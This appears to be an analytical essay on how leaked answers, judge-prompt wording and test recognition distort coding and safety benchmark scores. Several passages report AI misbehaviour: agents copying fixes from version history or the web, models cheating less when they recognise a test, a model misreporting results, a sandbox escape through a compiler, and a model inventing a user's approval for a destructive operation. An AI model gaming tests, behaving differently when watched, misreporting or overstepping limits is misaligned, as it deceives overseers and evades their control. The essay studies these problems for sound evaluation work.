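A leaked answer helps only the models that have memorised it or go looking for it, whereas a grading fault can fail a model that did nothing unusual. The same leak can therefore raise one model's score by twenty points and leave another's almost unchanged. In 2026 several groups closed such leaks in coding benchmarks and compared the models' scores with and without the leaks. In one set of results, a model fell from third to last out of 17.

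### How one leak reaches many items

The fixes for the bugs in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro are public, so a developer who collects training text online can pick up the answers to hundreds of items at once. This may explain the memorised fixes that OpenAI found in its audit of SWE-bench Verified.

Answers can also remain available while the test runs. A benchmark's makers usually prepare every item's container the same way, so if they copy each project's complete version history, every container holds the fix for its own item. An open internet connection has a similar effect because the fixes are still online. A model that has learned to search these places can do so on every item.

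Copying a fix raises the score only on items that the model would otherwise have failed. If a model copies working fixes on u items and could have solved a share p of them unaided, the leak adds

u × (1 − p)

passes. Suppose A and B each copy the fix on 100 items. A could have solved 80 of them and B could have solved 60, so A gains 20 passes and B gains 40. The leak is a differential fault even if both models use it equally often, and in practice some use it far more than others. If it affects every project in the benchmark, leaving out one cluster at a time will not reveal it.

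### Cursor's standard and sealed tests

Cursor sells a code editor and trains its own coding model, Composer. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes how the company tested models in a standard environment and a sealed one. The sealed environment replaces the project's history with a new one that contains only the starting code, and blocks the internet except for sites that supply software packages. Cursor restores the original history only for grading.

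The company tested 18 configurations, each a model at a particular effort setting, on SWE-bench Multilingual, which has 300 items in several programming languages. Six of them show the range of results:

| Configuration | Standard environment | Sealed environment | Drop in items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (max) | 1st, 91.16% | 1st, 82.03% | 27 |
| Opus 4.8 (low) | 8th, 79.51% | 14th, 74.36% | 15 |
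| Composer 2.5 | 9th, 79.15% | 18th, 71.60% | 23 |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 10th, 79.00% | 11th, 75.20% | 11 |
| Opus 4.6 (max) | 15th, 76.33% | 8th, 76.06% | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 (medium) | 18th, 75.30% | 15th, 74.20% | 3 |

In the standard environment, Composer led Opus 4.6 (max) by eight or nine items. In the sealed environment, Composer lost about 23 items and Opus 4.6 lost about one, so Composer finished 13 items behind. All nine configurations below Composer had been within 12 items of it and lost at most 11 or 12, so they all overtook it.

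The top three kept their places, but scores in the middle of the sealed ranking are too close for exact places to mean much. Only 2.8 points separate 8th place from 16th, and Bjarnason and colleagues found that single-run scores on SWE-bench Verified vary by at least 2.2 points. Most of Cursor's scores don't correspond to whole numbers of items, so they are probably averages over several runs, which would reduce this variation. Composer's 7.5-point drop is harder to attribute to chance than its last place, where it is only one point behind the next model.

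The drops were larger on the 731 public items of SWE-Bench Pro. Opus 4.8 (max) fell 14.1 points, from 87.1% to 73.0%, or about 103 items. Composer fell 20.7 points, from 74.7% to 54.0%, or about 151 items. Opus 4.6 lost less than one point.

Cursor also had a model read the records of all 731 attempts by Opus 4.8 (max), without telling it which had passed. The model judged that Opus had found the fix online and reproduced it almost word for word in 57% of attempts, and had taken it from the version history in another 9%. In one attempt on SWE-bench Multilingual, an agent tried to reproduce a bug with a copy of the program already installed in the container. That copy was newer than the fix, so the bug did not appear. The agent concluded that someone had already solved the problem and began searching for the solution.

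The auditor classified about 400 of Opus 4.8's passes on SWE-Bench Pro (63%) as copied. Sealing the environment lowered the score by only about 103 items, so Opus could probably have solved about three quarters of the 400 unaided. Counting every copied pass as a failure would have reduced its score to about 32%, less than half its score in the sealed environment. Auditors can tell from a transcript that a model copied an answer, but they have to rerun the item in a sealed environment to find out whether the model needed it.

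Cursor has an interest in the outcome because it promotes CursorBench, its own benchmark built from non-public code, but its own model came last in the comparison. The SWE-bench team has since removed later history from its environments, but Cursor's copies predated this change.

### Datacurve's audit

Datacurve is a startup that builds training data for coding models (AI Engineer, 2026). In May 2026 it released DeepSWE, a rival to SWE-Bench Pro, along with an audit of both benchmarks. VentureBeat reports that Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark and had ten model configurations attempt every task three times, for about 900 attempts per benchmark, or 90 per configuration. A model judge then decided whether each solution really worked.

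According to this judge, the SWE-Bench Pro graders accepted wrong solutions 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time, compared with 0.3% and 1.1% for DeepSWE. VentureBeat describes about a third of the SWE-Bench Pro verdicts as wrong, which is roughly the sum of 8.5% and 24%. Adding them is correct if both are shares of all attempts. If 8.5% is a share of the wrong solutions and 24% a share of the correct ones, the overall error rate must be between the two.

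The SWE-Bench Pro containers included each project's full history, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 each copied the fix from it in more than 12% of the reviewed attempts. Copied fixes made up about 25% of Opus 4.6's passes and 18% of Opus 4.7's. Gemini models copied in about 1% of attempts, and GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did. For one model, 12% is only about 11 attempts, and these came from at most 30 tasks, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

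DeepSWE ranks the models differently and spreads their scores over 70 points, compared with 30 on SWE-Bench Pro. Claude Haiku 4.5 scores 39% on SWE-Bench Pro and zero on DeepSWE. The leak cannot explain all of the difference, because DeepSWE's solutions require about five and a half times as much new code as SWE-Bench Pro's. Epoch AI describes DeepSWE's 113 tasks as original work that never became part of the public projects, and the models attempt them without internet access. These precautions should limit memorisation and copying.

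Datacurve soon had to correct its own benchmark too. *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026) announced in June that grading would move to a separate, clean environment. The company had also fixed problems caused by changing software package versions and removed unreliable tests from some tasks. It said pass rates and model rankings stayed close to the original version's.

Like Cursor, Datacurve benefits if people lose confidence in SWE-Bench Pro. According to AI Engineer, DeepSWE has already replaced a SWE-Bench Pro component in an Artificial Analysis index of coding agents. Datacurve has published its tasks, harness and records of all attempts, so others can check the audit.

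### Tests by other groups

In its own runs of SWE-Bench Pro, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, saw models find fixes both in the version history and on the internet. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that it hid the history and blocked the main site that hosts the projects. CAIS warns that other copies of the benchmark may still be accessible, and that stronger models may get around these restrictions. It gives no scores from before and after the change, so its account confirms the leak but doesn't show how much it affected scores.

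Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories*, measured the effect. The researchers work for Amazon Web Services, which sells access to some of the models, but they were not promoting a rival benchmark. They ran each model five times on all 731 items, first in the public containers and then in copies without any history from after the bug report. The internet was off in both cases. They do not present the results as a ranking, but sorting the 17 models by score shows what the leak would do to one:

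| Model | Public containers | Later history removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1st, 59.90% | 2nd, 56.58% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 2nd, 58.57% | 1st, 57.45% |
| Qwen3-Coder Next | 3rd, 57.75% | 17th, 43.39% |
| Opus 4.6 | 4th, 57.45% | 8th, 50.58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7th, 54.00% | 4th, 54.50% |

Each score has a margin of error of about 1.6 points, so the change at the top could be due to chance. Qwen3-Coder Next's drop of more than 14 points, or about 105 items, is too large to be chance. Its developer had published a score of 44.3%, close to the result without the leak. Most other models' scores changed by about one point or less.

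These results, like Cursor's and Datacurve's, show that models vary greatly in how much they use the leak, but the results differ on which models use it. Opus 4.6 lost 6.87 points here and less than one point in Cursor's runs. GPT-5.4 never copied in Datacurve's sample, but here it opened the exact fix before passing 5.33% of the items, the highest share among the 13 models in the main comparison.

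The small size of Datacurve's sample may explain part of the disagreement about GPT-5.4. If a model copies in 5.33% of attempts, the chance of seeing no copying in 90 independent attempts is less than 1%. But if the model does the same thing on all three attempts at a task, there are only 30 independent chances, and the probability of seeing no copying rises to 19%. The groups also used different prompts and harnesses, which can affect how often a model searches the history.

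In one experiment, access to version histories did not raise a coding model's scores. In *SWE-Master*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained an open model while blocking the usual ways of reading those histories. When they lifted the block for a test on SWE-bench Verified, the model's score fell from 61.4% to 58.4%. The score of an earlier version, from before the last stage of training, fell from 57.8% to 57.0%.

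The final model searched the history on 28 items and passed 57% of them, about the same as its overall pass rate. Song and colleagues suggest that it had never learned to exploit such information, so these searches worked less well than its usual methods. The drops amount to 15 and 4 items, which ordinary variation between runs could explain, so access may not have done any harm either. If Song and colleagues are right, a model's training helps determine whether an open leak affects its score.

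### What sealing takes away

Programmers regularly consult version histories and the web, and a sealed environment can remove these tools along with the answers. A model's score could therefore fall because it needs documentation rather than because it had been copying. Jain accepts that some tests should leave access open because they measure how well a model uses the resources around a project.

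Cursor's comparison cannot fully separate the two explanations, because the sealed environment also lacked the older history and most of the web. The auditor's findings suggest that copying caused much of Opus 4.8's drop, but Cursor gives no such breakdown for Composer. Gupta and colleagues' comparison is less vulnerable to this objection, because their models kept the code and the older history and lost only what came after the bug report, which nobody fixing the bug at the time could have consulted. Qwen3-Coder Next still fell to last place in that comparison.

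Removing only the later information from the web is harder. CAIS blocked the main hosting site, but one agent in Cursor's tests found another page that showed the hidden tests and the fix. Cursor's stricter filter blocks such pages, but it also blocks ordinary documentation. Even a site that supplies software packages may offer a later version of the project with the bug already fixed.

A fair comparison also has to keep the rest of the software the same. CAIS found that GPT-5.4-nano scored 37.4% with a plain command line and 52.1% with OpenAI's Codex software, a larger difference than the leak made for Opus 4.8. If an evaluator changed this software and sealed the environment at the same time, nobody could tell which change had lowered the score.

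Jain reports that models also looked for existing fixes more often when the prompt told them to keep working without stopping. Gupta and colleagues tested the effect of prompts directly by telling four Qwen models to inspect the version history before editing any file. In the public containers, the instruction raised Qwen3.6 27B's score from 51.4% to 66.8%, above all 17 scores obtained with ordinary prompts. With neither the later history nor the instruction, the model scored 49.7%.

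Some of that gain may have come from legitimate use of older history, because the sealed runs that the researchers used for comparison did not include the instruction. But the leak's effect depends on the prompt as well as the model. To correct a published score, an evaluator therefore has to rerun the models with the same prompt and without access to the fixes, rather than subtract the drop that another group measured.

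### Memorised answers and fresh versions

Sealing the environment does not remove answers that a model memorised in training. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *CleanScore*, look for these by rewriting questions. For each item they prepared two fresh versions with different wording but the same facts, numbers and answer. They then calculated

D = result on the original − average result on the fresh versions.

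A model that passes the original and only one of the fresh versions has D = 0.5 on that item. A positive average over many items means the public wording gives the model an advantage.

A rewritten question may also be harder than the original. To control for this, Opoku and Banahene wrote 100 private questions and rewrote them in the same way. No model could have memorised these questions, so a gap between scores on the two versions would have to come from the rewriting or from chance.

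One study tested five open models on 200 school mathematics problems from GSM8K and 200 science questions from ARC-Challenge. No model showed an advantage that met the study's standard of evidence. But that standard was so strict that in simulations it detected a ten-point advantage only 5% of the time on GSM8K and 11% on ARC-Challenge.

They also leaked answers on purpose to see what the method would miss. They trained four small models on the original wording of 100 GSM8K items. Compared with items left out of the training, accuracy rose by 25 points on the original wording and by 19 points on versions the models had never seen. The audit measures only the difference between these two gains, so it would have shown an advantage of about 6 points.

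On ARC-Challenge, a deliberate leak raised one model's accuracy by 49 points, and the audit detected none of that increase. The reworded questions kept the same answer options, so the model could still recognise the correct one. Replacing a leaked benchmark with reworded questions may therefore leave a contaminated model with much of its advantage.

It is less clear whether memorised answers often change rankings. Opoku and Banahene discuss Xiao and Cheng's (2026) reanalysis of 47 public models. Its title states that contamination inflates scores but rarely reorders leaderboards. This is plausible for popular question sets, because many developers train on similar web text, so their models may gain similar amounts. But Xiao and Cheng also measure contamination by comparing original questions with paraphrases, so they may miss the part of the advantage that survives rewording.

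Rewriting questions takes work, so Opoku and Banahene calculated how few would be enough to rank their five models by scores on the fresh versions. They drew random subsets of the 200 items and compared each subset's ranking with the full one:

| Items used | Pairs in the right order, GSM8K | All five in the right order, GSM8K | Pairs in the right order, ARC-Challenge | All five in the right order, ARC-Challenge |
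|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 92% | 39% | 78% | 15% |
| 50 | 95% | 50% | 86% | 25% |
| 100 | 97% | 62% | 94% | 49% |
| 150 | 98% | 73% | 97% | 67% |

The subsets share their items with the full set, so a new sample would probably agree with the full set less often. The complete order is hard to recover because a single swapped pair makes it wrong. On GSM8K, two of the models are one point apart on the fresh versions, while an estimate of one model's D from 100 items has a margin of error of about seven points.

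## Safety scores, judges and rare failures

Developers often compare a safety score with a fixed limit rather than with another model's score. A fault that changes every model's score in the same way can then lead to a wrong decision even if the ranking stays correct. A few responses can also decide the outcome, because a model near a strict limit rarely fails.

### A limit of 1%

Suppose a safety test has 1,000 harmful prompts, made from 100 templates with ten prompts each. A developer will release a model only if at most 1% of its responses are unsafe. The judge flags five responses, each from a different template, so the score is 0.5%. The limit allows ten unsafe responses, so six more would exceed it.

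The judge can make six or more mistakes by misjudging a single template. Suppose one template asks for a scene from a crime novel, and the judge mistakes ten harmless scenes for instructions. It then flags 15 responses, or 1.5%, and the developer rejects a model that meets the limit. The opposite mistake is more dangerous. Suppose another template asks for answers in code, the model gives unsafe answers to all ten prompts, and the judge can't read them. The real rate is 1.5%, but the judge still reports 0.5%. If the judge also misses ten unsafe responses from every other model, the ranking stays the same and doesn't reveal the error.

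When failures are rare, scattered false alarms distort the score more than scattered misses do. If u is the real unsafe rate, m the share of unsafe responses that the judge misses, and f the share of safe responses that it wrongly flags, then

recorded rate = u(1 − m) + (1 − u)f.

If five of 1,000 responses are unsafe, a judge that misses 20% of them lowers the count by only one, while a judge that wrongly flags 1% of the 995 safe responses raises it by about ten, which is enough to exceed the limit.

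### Twelve instructions for the same judge

Wang and colleagues' automated audit found major issues in 42.2% of safety items, often in the grading. Even without an obvious bug, the wording of a judge's instructions can change a safety score considerably. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 prompts for one judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Half told the judge to split each response into separate claims and check every claim, and half asked for a single overall verdict. The prompts also either gave the judge the role of an expert or simply described the task, and Zhang wrote three versions of each of the four combinations. All 12 prompts defined harm as specific information that someone could use to carry out the harmful act.

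Six models each answered 400 requests from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and Sonnet judged every answer under all 12 prompts. The last column applies an imaginary limit of 10% to Zhang's results:

| Model | Lowest unsafe rate | Highest unsafe rate | Judge prompts under which the model meets a 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% | 0 of 12 |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% | 2 of 12 |
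| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% | 3 of 12 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% | 6 of 12 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 12 of 12 |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% | 12 of 12 |

DeepSeek V3's rate varied by 24.2 percentage points, or about 97 of the 400 requests. Most of this came from wording alone, since the rate differed by up to 20.1 points between three versions of the same kind of prompt. For five of the six models, the third version gave the highest rate in all four combinations.

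The rankings were much more stable than the rates. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other, averaged 0.89. Six models form 15 pairs, so two judge prompts typically disagreed about the order of only one pair. DeepSeek V3 had the highest unsafe rate under every prompt. But three of the six models would pass the 10% limit under some prompts and fail it under others.

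Agreement on individual responses was lower. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, averaged 0.62 between pairs of judge prompts. In a further experiment with three judge models, kappa fell to 0.47 and tau to 0.74. That experiment can't separate the effect of the judge model from that of the prompt wording, because one of the models, GLM-5, handled all the prompts in the third version, which had also been the strictest with Sonnet.

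Much of the disagreement was about copyright. The unsafe rate for copyright requests varied by 39.6 points between prompts, compared with at most 5.4 points in any other category and none in harassment. Copyright requests make up a quarter of the set, so this variation moves the overall rate by 9.9 points. Averaged over the six models, the overall rate ranged from 5.7% to 17.6%, so copyright could account for most of the difference. Zhang suggests that people could reasonably disagree about whether some of these responses, such as paraphrases of protected text, are harmful.

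Zhang had no human labels to show which judge prompt was most accurate, and the strictest may be the best. The results show that a limit means little unless the evaluator also specifies the judge and its exact instructions. Zhang suggests reporting the range of scores over several wordings of the prompt. If that range includes the limit, the test does not show whether the model meets it.

Sonnet also judged its own answers in this experiment, and a judge may be lenient toward its own developer's models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them.

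### Grades relative to a reference system

Comparing each model with a reference system might cancel a judge's mistakes if the judge makes similar ones on every model. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) use this approach in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* to test how well models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. They gave eight open-weight systems 264 harmful prompts, 24 in each of 11 hazard categories, first in plain form and then rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. A panel of judge models flagged 11.08% of the responses to the plain prompts and 18.65% of those to the jailbreaks.

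The researchers measured the judges' accuracy on 859 responses that people had labeled. The judges passed 16.4% of the unsafe responses and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. Maple and colleagues had tuned the panel to miss few unsafe responses, which tends to cause more false alarms. The labels may contain errors too. Nine reviewers labeled the first 40 responses and mostly agreed on the final verdicts, but one reviewer labeled the rest. If that person misunderstood a rule, the same error could affect many labels.

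The measured error rates can't apply unchanged to the whole benchmark. A judge that flags 37.9% of safe responses would give every system an unsafe rate of at least 37.9%, even a perfectly safe one, yet the reported rates are far lower. False alarms must be less common on the benchmark's own responses, perhaps because more of those responses are simple refusals. Putting 16.4% and 37.9% into the formula therefore wouldn't correct the published scores.

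The choice of prompts may have increased the number of false alarms. Maple and colleagues kept only prompts for which the judges had flagged at least two of 12 systems, then preferred those that most systems had answered safely. This favours prompts with two or three flags, and if a judge is error-prone, some of those flags will be wrong. People then selected prompts that were clear and had an obviously harmful aim, but this selection does not show whether the flagged responses were unsafe.

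The benchmark's one absolute limit is for the grade "Excellent", which requires that no more than 0.1% of a system's responses be unsafe. On the 264 plain prompts, a single flagged response is 0.38%, so a system can lose the grade because of one false alarm.

The other grades depend on a system's unsafe rate divided by that of the reference system, a smaller model that did well on the plain prompts. A ratio of up to 0.5 is "Very Good", between 0.5 and 1.5 is "Good", from 1.5 to 3 is "Fair", and 3 or more is "Poor". If the judge misses the same share of every system's unsafe responses, all the rates shrink by the same factor and the ratios stay the same. False alarms do not cancel in this way, even when the judge makes them equally often on every system. Suppose it misses nothing but wrongly flags 10% of safe responses:

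| | Real unsafe rate | Correct ratio and grade | Recorded unsafe rate | Recorded ratio and grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer system | 2% | 0.25, Very Good | 11.8% | 0.69, Good |
| Reference system | 8% | 1, Good | 17.2% | 1, Good |
| Less safe system | 30% | 3.75, Poor | 37.0% | 2.15, Fair |

The false alarms add more to low rates than to high ones, so they push every ratio toward 1. The order stays correct, but the best system loses a grade and the worst gains one.

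Maple and colleagues consider the judges stable enough for relative grading, but acknowledge that errors may vary with the attack, the hazard, the system, and the length and format of responses. An error confined to the reference system would affect all the other grades. If the judge recorded twice the correct rate for the reference, an equally safe system would rise from "Good" to "Very Good".

Jailbreaks make such differences more likely, because some ask for encoded or unusual responses. Three of the eight systems had lower unsafe rates under attack than on the plain prompts. These systems may have recognised the attacks or failed to understand the rewritten requests, or the judges may have failed to decode unsafe answers. Maple and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right. They left one attack out of the results after finding that the judges could not handle it properly.

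### The mean, the worst category and any failure

The choice of summary also affects how much a judge's errors matter. A *worst-category score* is the highest unsafe rate in any category, while an *any-failure rule* rejects a model after a single unsafe response. Suppose the 1,000 prompts in the earlier example are split evenly into ten categories, and the model's five real failures each fall in a different category.

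| What the judge does | Mean | Worst category | Any failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 0.5% | 1% | Yes |
| Misses one failure | 0.4% | 1% | Yes |
| Misses all five failures | 0% | 0% | No |
| Wrongly flags one response in every category | 1.5% | 2% | Yes |
| Wrongly flags all ten responses from one template, in a category with no real failures | 1.5% | 10% | Yes |

Each error moves the mean by the same amount, whichever category it is in. In this example, the worst-category score changes little with scattered errors but a lot when the judge misjudges a template. The same is true of misses. If the ten flags from one template are correct and the judge can then no longer read those responses, the mean falls from 1.5% to 0.5%, while the worst-category score falls from 10% to 1%.

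Scattered false alarms also inflate the worst-category score, because it comes from whichever category has the most by chance. If a judge wrongly flags 0.5% of a perfectly safe model's responses at random, the mean is 0.5% on average, but the worst-category score is about 1.8%. Under the any-failure rule, the model fails more than 99% of the time because, as with the rule that counts any of k attempts, each additional response is another chance for a false alarm. The any-failure rule is less affected by missed failures, since the judge has to catch only one real failure.

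The MLCommons results reveal another weakness of the worst-category score:

| Hazard category | Unsafe rate, plain prompts | Unsafe rate, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual Content | 20.31% (highest) | 17.67% |
| Intellectual Property | 14.06% | 22.66% (highest) |
| Indiscriminate Weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% |
| Violent Crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% |
| All 11 categories | 11.08% | 18.65% |

The jailbreaks raised the mean by 7.57 points but the worst-category score by only 2.35. The two largest increases, for violent crimes and indiscriminate weapons, had no effect on the worst-category score because neither category ever had the highest rate. A high rate of copyright violations may also do less harm than a low rate of help with weapons.

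Setting a separate limit for each category would solve this problem, but each category's rate would be based on few responses. The rate for violent crimes on plain prompts comes from three flagged responses out of 192 across all eight systems. Each system has 24 plain prompts per category, so one wrong verdict changes its rate for that category by more than four percentage points.

### Models that recognise a test

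A pass can also be misleading even when the judge's verdict is correct. If a model behaves safely because it recognises a test, the result does not show how it would behave in ordinary use. Suppose a model acts unsafely in 2% of ordinary cases but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 75% of the prompts as tests, its unsafe rate on the benchmark is 0.5%, well below a 1% limit. Neither more prompts of the same kind nor a better judge would reveal the problem.

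In a 2025 talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported experiments in which removing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour and adding such awareness reduced it.

A small experiment on newer models suggests that this effect can differ greatly between models. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), a researcher who writes as peralice gave two Claude models a task on which they could cheat. Starting the prompt with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it tentative. If the result holds, the same hint could change one model's measured safety by 27 points and barely change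 another's.

However, models can also do worse in tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's safety evaluations with their decisions in similar real situations. The models were working on long tasks and had to respond to warnings, restrictions or obstacles. All six made the right decision less often in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference to its success rate. Telling it what the evaluation measured raised the rate, and giving it a false objective lowered it.

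These findings may be compatible with peralice's, because the added line mentioned a test and also described the benchmark as measuring behaviour, which gave Fable 5.2 a clue about the objective. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* also found that a model's guess about the objective matters. The open model Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described a test of instruction-following than when it described a test of safety.

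*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) warns that benchmark scores can become optimistic upper bounds on how safely a model will act. The concern is reasonable when a model correctly guesses that a test is about safety, but Hsu and Arnesen's results show that scores can also understate how safely a model will act. Subtracting a standard amount for test recognition therefore cannot correct a safety score.

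Correlations between recognising a test and behaving safely are also hard to interpret. *SayDo* (2026) tests the safety of models in chat and in control of simulated robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, compared with 39% of the others. But the episodes that looked most like tests may also have contained the most obvious hazards. In one episode, a model wrote that the correct response might be to refuse, decided that the evaluation probably required it to pour the liquid, and poured it. The researchers did not find that recognising a test systematically influenced outcomes.

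Reading a model's reasoning does not reliably show how often it recognises a test. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* finds that most of the open models it examined almost never mentioned being tested, and warns that models may act on this awareness without mentioning it. Anthropic therefore also examines its models' internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company found signs that test awareness had shaped a significant choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models.

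The post mainly criticises Anthropic for not estimating how much these choices changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, readers cannot tell from the 43% whether the model would still meet a safety limit in ordinary use. Evaluators could learn more by running the same tasks with different hints about their purpose and, where possible, comparing the results with real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did.

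### Should a safety score ignore outliers?

Since one misjudged template can push a model over a limit, an evaluator might want a summary that resists such errors. The argument runs as follows:

1. A safety score should describe the model's behaviour, without the judge's mistakes.
2. Judges' mistakes can come in groups, such as ten false alarms from one template.
3. When real failures are rare, a large share of the flagged responses may be false alarms.
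4. A robust summary limits the influence of a few unusual results.
5. A safety score should therefore use a robust summary.

The premise about false alarms has some support. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, for example, people found that many flagged responses were harmless. The weak point is the step from limiting unusual results to describing the model correctly. The reply to the argument is:

1. A safety test is largely a search for rare failures.
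2. A rare failure and a false alarm look the same in a table of results.
3. A rule that discards unusual results without examining them treats both in the same way.
4. A robust summary can therefore remove the failures that the test was meant to find.

Suppose the judge flags 15 of the 1,000 responses, and the evaluator discards the 1% of results at each end before taking the average. This removes ten flagged responses and ten unflagged ones, leaving five flagged responses out of 980, or 0.51%. If ten of the flags were false alarms, this is close to the real rate of 0.5%. If all 15 were correct, the real rate is 1.5%, and trimming has hidden ten failures, as many as were missed by the judge that could not read coded answers. The trimmed score is the same in both cases, so the evaluator can only tell whether it is right by checking the responses.

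On a pass/fail safety test, the typical response is safe for almost every model, and the amount of harm depends on the exceptions. In a million similar requests, the difference between unsafe response rates of 0.5% and 1.5% is 10,000 unsafe responses. This is a reason not to trim the scores, though someone might argue that a score should describe typical behaviour.

A robust summary can discard rare but important failures, as a case in Anthropic's system card shows. An outside partner tested Fable 5.1 in a sandbox meant to keep it away from other files. In one of thousands of trials, the model used a compiler to read files outside the sandbox. The partner searched its earlier records, found that Fable 5 had done the same unnoticed, and fixed the vulnerability. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity because the models had not hidden their actions or altered anything outside the test.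 Still, trimming even 0.1% of the results would have removed this trial from the score, although it revealed both a flaw in the test environment and an earlier model's failure.

Robust methods are safer for combining judges' verdicts than for combining scores across prompts. For example, evaluators could give each response to several judges and take the majority verdict. This limits the influence of one unusual judge and still counts every response. It doesn't help if most judges make the same mistake.

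### Checking the failures first

A compromise is to have people check every flagged response before calculating the score, and then to report the confirmed failures by cluster beside the mean. This keeps rare failures in the score and removes false alarms. It works in two of the three situations from the example:

| What really happened | Judge's score | Score after checking the flags | Confirmed failures by template |
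|---|---|---|---|
| 5 failures, plus 10 false alarms from one template | 1.5% | 0.5%, correct | 1 in each of five templates |
| 15 failures, all flagged | 1.5% | 1.5%, correct | 10 in one template, 1 in each of five others |
| 15 failures, 10 of them missed | 0.5% | 0.5%, too low | 1 in each of five templates |

When the judge misses every failure from one template, the final report is the same as for a model with only five failures. Checking flagged responses can only lower the score, so reviewers also need to read some of the responses the judge passed.

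The chance of finding a missed failure depends on how the reviewers choose those responses. If ten failures are hidden among the 995 passes, a random sample of 100 has a 65% chance of including at least one. If the reviewers instead read one passed response from each of the 100 templates, they will find one, because all ten responses from the misjudged template are unsafe. If the judge had missed only some failures in a template, finding one would again depend partly on chance.

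Human reviewers can also dismiss real failures. The few runs in which a grader had flagged Fable 5.2 for cheating looked like false alarms caused by bugs when peralice skimmed them. A closer look showed that the model had cheated and had misreported the numbers in its own code. Reviewers should therefore have to give evidence for rejecting a flag, and a second person could check the rejections. This is manageable for 15 flagged responses, but not for thousands.

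Listing failures by template helps people interpret the mean. A model that fails on all ten prompts from one template and on five other prompts has the same 1.5% unsafe rate as a model with 15 failures in 15 different templates. If ordinary users rarely write anything like that one template, the first model may cause less accidental harm. A developer may also be able to fix a single weakness more easily than 15 unrelated ones. But an attacker who discovers the template can use it repeatedly, with a success rate close to 100%.

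Checking responses does not help when a model recognises that it is being tested, because reviewers would correctly confirm that the model had behaved safely. Checking also can't find failures that never occurred during the test. If a model fails in one of every 10,000 independent cases, a test with 1,000 prompts has about a 90% chance of containing no failures. Anthropic acknowledges that some behaviours are too rare for any feasible number of test investigations to characterise well.

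The company also monitors internal use of its models, where it has found several kinds of misbehaviour in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it checked. In one case, Fable 5.1 needed a user's explicit approval for a destructive operation that would free up computing power. It passed the approval check by inventing a quotation from the user giving permission.
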